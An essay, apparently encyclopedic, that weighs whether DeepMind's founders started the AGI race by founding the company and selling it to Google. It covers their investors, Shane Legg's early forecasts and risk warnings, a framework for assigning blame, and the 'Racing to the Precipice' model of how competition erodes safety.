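# Responsibility for the AI race: DeepMind's founding and its 2014 sale to Google

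## What DeepMind did, and what it is accused of starting

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. From the start, the founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also said from the start that machines more intelligent than humans could be catastrophic. Sixteen years after DeepMind's founding, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others are competing to build such machines. People disagree about how far DeepMind's founding and sale started that competition and, if they did, who deserves blame.

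Hassabis came to AI through games. According to Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he was among the best chess players in the world for his age at twelve and worked for a video-game company at sixteen. He then earned a computer science degree at Cambridge and a doctorate in neuroscience. He pictured DeepMind as a cross between Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme that the United States began because it feared Germany would get the weapon first. Legg, a machine-learning researcher, met Hassabis at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Suleyman had worked in charity and policy. He left DeepMind for a post at Google at the end of 2019 and, as Gizmodo noted, is now chief executive of Microsoft AI.

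| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London. |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. |
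| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the title of CEO and becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. |

The merger tied DeepMind's research to Google's products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced it jointly with Hassabis. In *Google DeepMind*, they promised employees faster progress and safer systems. Hassabis ran the combined unit for three years.

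There are two accounts of why he stopped, and both may be true. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, wrote that Hassabis chose to hand over the role so that he could spend his time on "the big picture" now that AGI was, in his words, "close at hand". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the change to months of delay to Google's next flagship model and the loss of senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and nobody holds a separate CEO title.

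Hassabis has kept his new posts since then. On 16 September 2026 the company opened the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described as a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google. At the end of November Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that AGI was still the laboratory's guiding ambition, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. These changes affect who can steer Google's AI work today, but not what the founders controlled in 2010 and 2014, when they made the decisions now in dispute.

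### The charge

The case against DeepMind consists of three claims about three separate acts. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

DeepMind's founders made AGI a project that investors would fund by building a company around it. Few people with money took the idea seriously in 2010, and a company with well-known backers gave later entrepreneurs a precedent to cite. This claim holds only if someone followed the precedent, either a later founder or an investor who would otherwise have avoided AGI or come to it years later. It does not require that DeepMind was reckless, because even a very careful company could have had the same effect on everyone who watched it raise money.

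DeepMind's founders are accused of putting the leading AGI laboratory in the hands of one giant company by selling to Google, and of alarming people who did not trust that company with it. These two effects need separate evidence, because Google's money and computers may have sped up DeepMind's work whether or not outsiders were alarmed, and the sale may have alarmed outsiders even if it changed little inside the laboratory. The buyer also matters because a listed company answers to shareholders. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 after 27 years to start a research company, told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in its financial interest, as Nolan reported. He was explaining his own venture, not the 2014 sale, but critics of the sale have the same constraint in mind.

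The last claim is that Google's promise of a safety board reassured people but bound nobody. Google agreed, as a condition of the purchase, to set up the board to oversee the technology. An empty promise does not start a race by itself, but it does harm when someone relies on it, such as a founder who would otherwise have refused to sell, an employee who would have objected, or an official who would have asked for rules. This claim is also in some tension with the one about the sale, because a person reassured by the board would have had little reason to start a rival laboratory out of fear of Google. Both claims can be true only if the sale and the board affected different people, or the same people at different times.

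People also tell much of this causal story as praise. Endorsing *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, the historian Chris Miller credited Hassabis with having "set off the AI revolution". An endorsement is weak evidence, but the book itself draws on over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as material from his rivals and from Suleyman, who is now estranged from him. Still, an admirer who credits DeepMind with setting off the revolution has accepted much of what the accuser needs to show. The remaining questions are whether the result was bad and whether the founders should have foreseen it.

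### What counts as starting a race

In this charge, a race means that several developers each hurry, or cut precautions, because they expect another to get there first. That motive separates a race from ordinary competition, in which two bakeries on the same street can both work hard without either one taking its bread out of the oven too early for fear of the other.

Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of a race. When Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" in his November interview, he may have been expressing only commercial ambition. Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the same interview, gives better evidence. Kavukcuoglu described reaching AGI first as the company's fixed compass, and Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had come out of early retirement to drive its AI work, dismayed by Google's stumbles since OpenAI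 released ChatGPT in late 2022. Brin was speeding up in response to a rival's success. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) called the pressure on Google from OpenAI and Anthropic an "arms race".

Cutting precautions, the other half of the definition, needs separate evidence. Kavukcuoglu said in the interview that AI models increasingly help build their successors, and that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of worries about losing control. A developer that hurries but keeps its precautions is still racing, though less dangerously than one that drops them.

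Developers have not agreed on what counts as AGI. Hassabis reserves the term for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, a stricter standard than the ability to do most intellectual work. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Legg uses a lower threshold, which he calls "minimal" AGI, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He also considers it premature to claim, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI recently have, that AGI already exists, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The race can continue without an agreed definition, because each developer need only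 believe that another might get there first. The vagueness probably makes matters worse, because it is hard to tell how far ahead a rival is.

A race-starting act is a decision that leads others to enter or speed up a race they would otherwise have stayed out of or run more slowly. If DeepMind had worked day and night from 2010 and no one had responded, it would have started nothing. Whether its sale to Google was a race-starting act depends on what others would have done without the sale. If OpenAI's founders would have opened the same laboratory in the same month anyway, the sale did not start them racing, even if they often mentioned it. If they would have opened it three years later, the sale did speed up the race, even though a race was coming anyway.

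### Causing something and being to blame for it

An audience is sitting on the grass at an open-air concert when a woman near the front stands up to see better. The people behind her lose their view, so they stand too, and within a few minutes the whole crowd is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before. The woman is causally responsible for this, meaning that she helped bring it about, whether or not she did wrong. Whether she is to blame is a separate question. If she had stood because of a cramp, or had good reason to think nobody was sitting behind her, most people would excuse her, even though she would have played the same part in causing it.

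Blame, then, is moral fault for an outcome. It has four conditions:

- Causal part: the person's act must have helped to produce the outcome.
- Control: the person must have been able to decide whether to do it.
- Knowledge: the person must have known of the risk, or have been in a position where they ought to have known.
- A better option: some other course must have been open that the person could reasonably have taken and that would have carried less risk.

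Someone who fails to meet any one of these conditions has an excuse. The woman at the concert meets the last condition if she could have moved to the side of the field, and fails it if standing was the only way to see whether her child was safe. Everyone behind her also made a choice, and this complicates DeepMind's case much more than hers, because the people who responded to DeepMind were wealthy, well informed and under no compulsion to build anything.

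The conditions are easier to meet for some of DeepMind's acts than for others. The founders plainly controlled whether to start a company. They had much less control over what Google did with it after the sale, though they did choose to sell. The better options also vary: not founding the company, founding it and staying independent, or selling on terms that a court would enforce. A single verdict on DeepMind would hide these differences, since a person could conclude that the founders were right to start the company and wrong to sell it, or that the sale was reasonable but its safety condition was careless.

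The catastrophe that the founders feared has not happened, so the blame is for the race and whatever danger it adds to a technology that someone might have built anyway. People do blame others for creating risks that have not yet caused harm, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits nobody. But the amount of blame then depends on how much risk was added, and the people who build AI disagree about that.

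### Why the founders' own warnings matter

The founders of DeepMind cannot plead ignorance of the dangers of AI in general, as the makers of a harmful technology usually can, because they were among those warning about them, and they still are. In September 2026 Legg warned that AI must not advance faster than the means to control it. He called a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the release of the most advanced models "worth considering", CNA reported. The following month Hassabis said at a summit in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. The Free Press Journal reported his remarks second-hand. According to the same article, he also argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

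Suleyman's position is the most awkward. "We should not create something that we can't control," he said in a television interview in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. On 15 October he told Microsoft's staff that the company had a stronger base model than the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The comparison comes from Microsoft's own private tests, so it is weak evidence of which model is better, but it shows a founder of DeepMind measuring his progress against a rival's while working for a company that competes with DeepMind.

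The knowledge condition concerns what the three men knew in 2010 or 2014, which statements from 2026 cannot settle. It requires them to have known that founding a company, or selling it to Google, would bring in competitors, not just that AI could be dangerous. A person who was right about the technology could still have been naive about how other people would respond to it.

The warnings count against the founders under the knowledge condition, because the founders cannot claim that they did not know about the danger. But the warnings also support their best defence, which is that if somebody was going to build AGI, it was better for people who took the danger seriously to do it first. This helps them under the condition about a better option, because they believed the alternative to DeepMind was a less careful laboratory, not a world in which nobody tried.

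## How people worried about AI founded and funded an AGI company, 2009 to 2013

Legg warned audiences about superhuman machines before he co-founded a company to build them. Mallaby traces the bond between Hassabis and Legg to a lecture Legg gave in 2009 on machines that might subjugate or destroy humanity. Legg gave one lecture that fits this description on Halloween that year, to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. UKH+, a group for people who want technology to extend human abilities, hosted the talk. Wood (2009) published a detailed account, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, two days later. The account does not mention Hassabis, so Mallaby may mean a different talk, but it is good evidence of what Legg was telling people a year before DeepMind existed.

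Legg's last slide was a forecast for the early 2020s. He assumed that desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a million billion calculations a second), that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network), and that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. He concluded that many research groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would get promising results and time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. But he expected nobody to have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way of designing AI so that it stays safe however intelligent it becomes. Wood described the danger that an almost human-level program, run on one of those supercomputers, might suddenly become far more intelligent than people, with unpredictable results.

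Wood considered two responses. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from other kinds of AGI to Friendly AI, because people were working independently in many parts of the world. He thought it would be reckless to hope that AGI would take longer than Legg expected. Within a year, Legg chose a response that Wood had not considered, which was to start a group working on AGI.

Legg's forecast is relevant to the charge against DeepMind because it included competitors from the beginning. If he believed his own slide, he thought he was entering a crowded field early rather than creating one. That helps him under the knowledge condition, at least for the founding, but only partly. He predicted that many groups would exist by the early 2020s, not that they would arrive at the same speed whatever he did.

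Legg did not want a single laboratory at this point either. In a 2009 blog post he criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and writer. As Legg understood it, the institute's view was that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. He called this "betting on one horse" and expected it to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. General safety work would continue in the background, and the main effort to make a design safe would begin once a team was making progress.

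DeepMind did not follow the first half of this scheme. According to Mallaby, Hassabis favoured the one-laboratory plan, in which a single careful project would gather the best researchers and reach AGI without competitors. Legg still believed in the second half, which left most of the safety work until late.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Hassabis and Legg needed an investor who would take them seriously, and they had Peter Thiel in mind. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund, paid for an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The Singularity is the moment when, its believers expect, machines will start improving themselves faster than people can follow. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the conference, and the lecture he gave in San Francisco in August 2010 was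 a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel.

In his talk, he told the audience that programmers had failed to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need. Researchers who tried to copy the brain's physical wiring were working at the wrong level, he said, as if they hoped to understand Microsoft Excel by taking a computer apart. He proposed borrowing the brain's general ways of processing information instead. Hodson describes him stalling just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then realised that he was announcing his ambition aloud. The talk was DeepMind's first public appearance, and the company's logo was in the corner of his first slide.

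Several sources give Yudkowsky a part in Hassabis meeting Thiel, though they differ on the details. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with more than eighty executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for the *New York Times*, reported that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on Mallaby's biography, adds that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted the conference and Hassabis met Thiel there.

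Metz and colleagues instead place the important conversation at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to use that interest, so he was pleased to find a chessboard in the living room. According to Business Insider, he told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day. The accounts of the conference and the party can both be true if the conference led to Hassabis's invitation to the party.

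Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave Yudkowsky a great deal of credit in a February 2023 post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, which said that he "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside the range of ideas that respectable people would discuss. But Altman was answering Yudkowsky's attacks on OpenAI, and he had his own reasons to point out that his critic had helped start the AI race. In the more detailed accounts, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis then persuaded Thiel to invest. Hassabis had prepared for a year and had a speaking slot at Thiel's own conference, so he would probably have reached Thiel some other way.

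Yudkowsky and his colleagues helped DeepMind more by creating the setting for the introduction than by making it. Their institute had given Legg a $10,000 prize for his work on the theory of superintelligent machines. Their conference brought together people who feared AGI and people who wanted it soon. Yudkowsky and Thiel had sat on the same panel a year before Hassabis spoke. In 2010 there were few other places where someone who wanted to build AGI could meet a billionaire who shared that goal.

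### Who invested, and what they wanted

Metz and colleagues reported that Thiel and his firm were DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Hodson says DeepMind raised £2 million in total, which must mean the first round only, since others invested later. Thiel and his firm therefore supplied about 70 per cent of that round. If he had refused, the founders would have had to raise most of the money from investors who, according to The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, laughed at the idea of building anything close to human-level intelligence.

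Thiel had said publicly what he wanted from AGI before he met Hassabis. At the 2009 Summit, Hodson reported, he told the audience that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up, because the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. On the panel with Yudkowsky, he said that once he had heard of the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world", according to The New Atlantis. These remarks are better evidence of his views than anything he might say now, because he had no stake in DeepMind to defend when he made them, but they concern AGI in general rather than DeepMind.

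The investment also made sense to people who only wanted to make money. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, championed it when most investors regarded AI as a dead end, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets, on the theory that the largest profits come from ideas that nearly everyone else has dismissed. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000 per cent when Google bought the company, or about fifty pounds for each pound invested.

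So Thiel, DeepMind's largest early backer, wanted speed and profit, and he doesn't ask for a say over safety in any of these accounts. The founders had little excuse for not knowing this, because he had said on stage that he was impatient, at the conference where they went looking for him. They may have thought that an impatient minority investor could do little harm, or that they had no alternative, which was probably true. Still, they started a project they considered dangerous with money from a man whose stated worry was that it would go too slowly.

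Elon Musk invested later and for a different reason. He met Hassabis about two years after the first investment, at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk said he planned to settle Mars so that humanity could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Metz and colleagues wrote that Musk had not thought of this danger and was left speechless. Musk soon invested so that he could be closer to the technology as it developed, breaking an informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run.

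Musk's investment is the clearest case of an investor wanting to watch a dangerous project. It also shows Hassabis using the danger to interest a possible backer. A warning about superintelligence made DeepMind sound important in a way that a talk on neuroscience could not, and it persuaded Musk, who otherwise had no particular reason to invest in a small British company. Musk got only a small stake, according to *Book Review*. It let him follow the company's work but gave him little power over it.

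Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, also gave money to research on the dangers of AI, and people sometimes describe him as one of DeepMind's first funders. According to a correction beneath the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, his investment fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He did not explain why he had invested. Judging by how he spent his money elsewhere, he probably wanted to monitor the project and have some influence over the people running it.

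LittleSis lists two more owners: Horizons Ventures, the Hong Kong firm that Solina Chau co-founded, and Scott Banister, a technology entrepreneur. It gives no sums, dates or reasons for their investments. Horizons was a professional investor in science companies, so the simplest explanation is that it hoped to make a profit.

Thiel stopped investing in late 2012. According to Mallaby, he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. ChatGPT was still ten years away, but large companies had begun to bid for researchers. Google agreed to pay $44 million for the services of Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students, after an auction that DeepMind had entered and quickly left. Once Google and its competitors were interested, an investor who makes his money by backing ideas before other people do had a reason to leave, but one who had invested to watch over a dangerous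 technology would have had more reason to stay. Thiel's departure suggests that he cared more about finding unpopular bets than about saving the world. It left Hassabis spending about half his time looking for money in California.

### What Legg expected and what he feared

Legg left a fuller written statement of his beliefs in these years than either of the other two founders. In 2011, when DeepMind was already at work, he answered questions that a blogger was sending to AI researchers. He gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe.

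He published a very similar forecast on his blog on the last day of that year, noting that he was again leaving it unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. He put the peak, the most likely year, at 2025 and the average at 2028. The halfway point of such a curve lies between the two, so the blog forecast implies slightly earlier AGI than the interview. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having programmers build them in. His present forecast for minimal AGI is close to the one he made then.

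The dates show that Legg thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive during his own career, so he saw the danger as a problem for his own generation. He had joined a company that was trying to build such AI.

The interviewer then asked how likely it was that badly done AI would cause human extinction. Legg replied that the answer depended heavily on definitions. If the question meant extinction within roughly a year of human-level AI, he did not know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI had been built badly, so quoting these figures as his estimate of the overall chance of disaster makes him sound gloomier than he was. Still, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to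 get rid of people would do it efficiently.

Metz and colleagues reported that the founders justified trying to build AGI partly by saying that they understood the risks and so believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from them. Legg gave a more technical reason. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI, he called it "a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he expected abstract safety analysis to be very shaky until they had a concrete understanding of AGI.

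One reader of the interview objected that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it. The reader argued that researchers could study a range of possible designs, check which were safe, and only then start building one of those. This objection is good in principle, and engineers work this way on bridges. It is harder to apply to machine learning, where people have often discovered what a method can do only by running it. Legg's experience in the field gave him some grounds for his view, but the view also supported what he was already doing, and he had less incentive than his critic to look for an alternative.

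The interviewer asked whether people were sufficiently aware of the risks, and Legg's reply is his most important answer for the charge against DeepMind. He said that awareness was too low but that raising it could do harm as well as good. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might secretly panic, and the result could be "some kind of arms race", which would probably be bad.

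So at least one founder, Legg, had foreseen a race two and a half years before the sale to Google. He imagined that news of the danger would set off the panic, whereas DeepMind's critics say the company set it off by its own example and then by selling itself. This difference partly excuses him. But he had already identified large companies as the likely racers and fear of falling behind as a plausible cause, and from there it was one more step to ask how the other companies would react if one of them bought DeepMind.

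Legg gave this answer after he and his colleagues started the company in 2010 but before they sold it. It therefore cannot prove what he expected at the founding, and the knowledge condition is easier to meet for the sale than for the founding, at least in his case. Hassabis and Suleyman did not necessarily know what Legg knew, though Hassabis had become close to him through their shared interest in this subject and frightened Musk when he discussed it with him over lunch.

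### What the money changed

The first £2 million was a small sum even then, but it paid for an office and staff to pursue an unfashionable aim. Hodson gives the official founding date as 15 November 2010, while other accounts use a date in September. The company moved into the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from University College London. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use intelligence to solve everything else.

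Before 2010, researchers who wanted to work on AGI usually had to do it quietly or on the side. Legg told his interviewer that serious study of AGI's risks would stay on the fringe until people took the prospect of human-level AI in their own lifetimes more seriously. DeepMind could offer these researchers a salary, colleagues and the chance to use the word AGI at work. Many of the early recruits came from Europe, where, as Hodson noted, Google and Facebook were not yet looking as hard. Hassabis was persuasive, and a former operations manager called him "a bit of a magnet". Metz and colleagues reported that he also told employees DeepMind would always remain independent, which he considered the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. That promise was part of the attraction for recruits who worried about AGI.

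The backers' names probably mattered as much as their money. Most investors cannot judge a plan to build AGI on its scientific merits, so they look at who else has invested, and a well-known backer makes them much more likely to join. Thiel was that backer for DeepMind. Hassabis met Musk at a conference held by Thiel's fund, and Tallinn's fund joined only after the first round.

This gives only some support to the claim that DeepMind made investors willing to fund AGI. The people who followed Thiel put their money into DeepMind, and nothing in these early rounds shows that its example led anyone to found or fund another AGI company.

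The worry that one well-funded AGI company would lead to others was already circulating among people DeepMind's founders knew, so the founders could have weighed it before they sold. When Founders Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, put $15 million into Vicarious, another AGI start-up, the online post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* described a hypothetical in which the deal would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years and pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on making AI more capable.

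### The program that played Atari

DeepMind needed to show that its approach worked, and it chose to do so with video games. This suited Hassabis, who had designed them, and continued a line of research that Legg had described in a talk at Birkbeck, about a program that could learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without being given the best strategies in advance.

The new system learned to play Atari games, including Space Invaders, Pong and Breakout, through reinforcement learning. It received the screen image and the score, but nobody told it what the objects were or how to play. At first it moved more or less at random. When a move led to a higher score, it adjusted its neural network to value similar moves more highly in similar situations. It also stored its past experiences and trained on them repeatedly, which let it learn more from each game. Hassabis had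 described a similar process at the Singularity Summit, in which the brain replays the day's events during sleep to extract general principles.

The team succeeded at a few of the easier games and then got stuck, according to *Book Review*. It made progress after recruiting David Silver, an expert in reinforcement learning who had studied with Hassabis at Cambridge and worked at his games company. In December 2013 an audience at the largest machine-learning conference watched the program play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall.

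Breakout is a trivial game, and a programmer could have written a good Breakout player by hand decades earlier. The result impressed people because the same learning method worked on one game after another without a programmer adapting it to each. This was a small, visible example of the generality DeepMind had been promising. In the 2011 interview, Legg had said that one sign of human-level AI getting close would be a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one game to the next. The Atari program learned a modest range of games this way, but it had to learn each one from scratch.

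Google and Facebook were already trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. The Breakout showing came later, though it is often treated as the moment when buyers noticed the company. Musk seems to have helped by accident when he boasted about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, as *Book Review* relates from Mallaby's book. Metz and colleagues attribute Page's desire to buy the company to a demonstration he saw of the program playing Atari games. Whichever came first, Page could judge the demonstration in a few minutes without having to believe in the Singularity or read a neuroscience paper.

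## The case for a careful laboratory going first, and why it invites a second

DeepMind's founders justified building AGI by their understanding of its dangers. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever DeepMind does.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape what happens afterwards.
3. Careful people should therefore try to be first.
4. The safest way for them to do it is to gather the best researchers in one laboratory that has no competitors.

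The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, objects that if nobody else was going to build AGI, careful people had no reason to hurry, and it would have been safest for no laboratory to build it. Readers would probably rather see Hassabis get to AGI first than Musk or Altman, but that preference does not settle whether anyone should be building it. The objection is much weaker if someone was certain to build AGI, because then the only open question is who would do it.

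The belief that the first builder shapes the outcome usually rests on a feedback loop in which each AI system writes the code for a better one, until nobody else can catch up. Mallaby doubts this. In a public interview for the *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where he is a fellow, he argued that even if the software improved that fast, its owner would still have to build data centres, find the electricity to run them and fit the system into one law firm after another. If he is right, a careful laboratory gains less by being first than the founders assumed, though developers who believe that the winner takes everything will still hurry.

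A single laboratory appeals to people worried about safety because it can take as long as it likes. But outsiders cannot easily check its work, and the people who run it end up with a great deal of power.

### From a secret camp to CERN

According to Mallaby, Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work solely on creating safe superintelligence, an idea that occasionally came up in conversation. It combined the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico with the hidden space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a gifted boy training for a war against aliens. Hassabis also liked that DeepMind's first office was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, he said this was perfect, "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

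The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes DeepMind's plan look more workable than it was. The government behind the Manhattan Project could enforce secrecy by law and control the supply of uranium. DeepMind had a few million pounds and a persuasive founder, and it could not stop a researcher from leaving or a billionaire from funding a second team. Even with the Manhattan Project's advantages, the United States was the only country with the bomb for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

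Hassabis now describes a more open arrangement. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments fund jointly. The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and understood each step before taking the next, and AGI would have arrived perhaps ten years later. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* quotes another interview in which he allowed for a delay of up to two decades. He argued that the public could have benefited sooner than that, because the scientists could have split off narrow systems along the way. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, which now helps researchers look for new drugs.

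CERN is a much better plan than a secret camp. It belongs to its member states, so countries that might have built a rival have a share in it instead, whereas everyone outside a secret camp has to trust people they cannot see. But at Stanford, Hassabis described the CERN plan as a wish, not something he had tried to arrange. He pointed to AlphaFold as a sign that this had been his vision, but DeepMind began AlphaFold in 2016, after Google bought the company, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in 2010.

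He blames the technology for what happened instead. Researchers had expected to need several more breakthroughs before machines could handle language, but language turned out to be much easier, and chatbots became a product that companies could improve by spending more money. This probably explains why the competition became so fierce, but not why DeepMind had a competitor in the first place, since OpenAI was founded almost seven years before ChatGPT was released.

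Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that he had been very worried about a race "15 years ago, 10 years ago", as more technology leaders realised how important AI would be. That dates his worry to around 2011 and 2016, before and after the sale to Google. People often overstate their own foresight in hindsight, but this recollection doesn't help him much, because it makes it harder for him to say that the competition surprised him. It also suggests that Legg was not the only founder who saw a race coming.

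### How competitors wear down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents a mathematical model of an AI race. It was published in October 2013, three months before Google confirmed the purchase. Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, which had given Legg his prize under an earlier name. DeepMind's founders knew people in this circle, but that does not show that they read the report.

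In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. µ therefore measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, and when it is large, a team gains little by reducing safety.

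A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams are equally cautious and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it has also made its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, as it does one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

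*s* = µ / (*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take every precaution. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With an enmity of 0.6 and µ at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.83, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.33, which raises the chance to 67 per cent. Only the winner can cause a disaster, but extra teams still add danger because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by being reckless.

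Teams usually know something about how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and Armstrong and colleagues found that it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

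The table applies their formulas with enmity at 0.6. It shows the chance of disaster when skill matters little (µ = 1) and when it matters a lot (µ = 6).

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 75% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 72% | 9.7% | 22% |

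Adding teams makes disaster more likely in most of these cases, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that, in its model, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A public demonstration of progress can therefore increase the danger even if the program itself is harmless. Two months after the report came out, DeepMind showed its Atari-playing program at the largest conference in its field.

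Armstrong and colleagues advised reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. This is good theoretical support for having one laboratory, because in the model a team with no rivals to beat takes every precaution.

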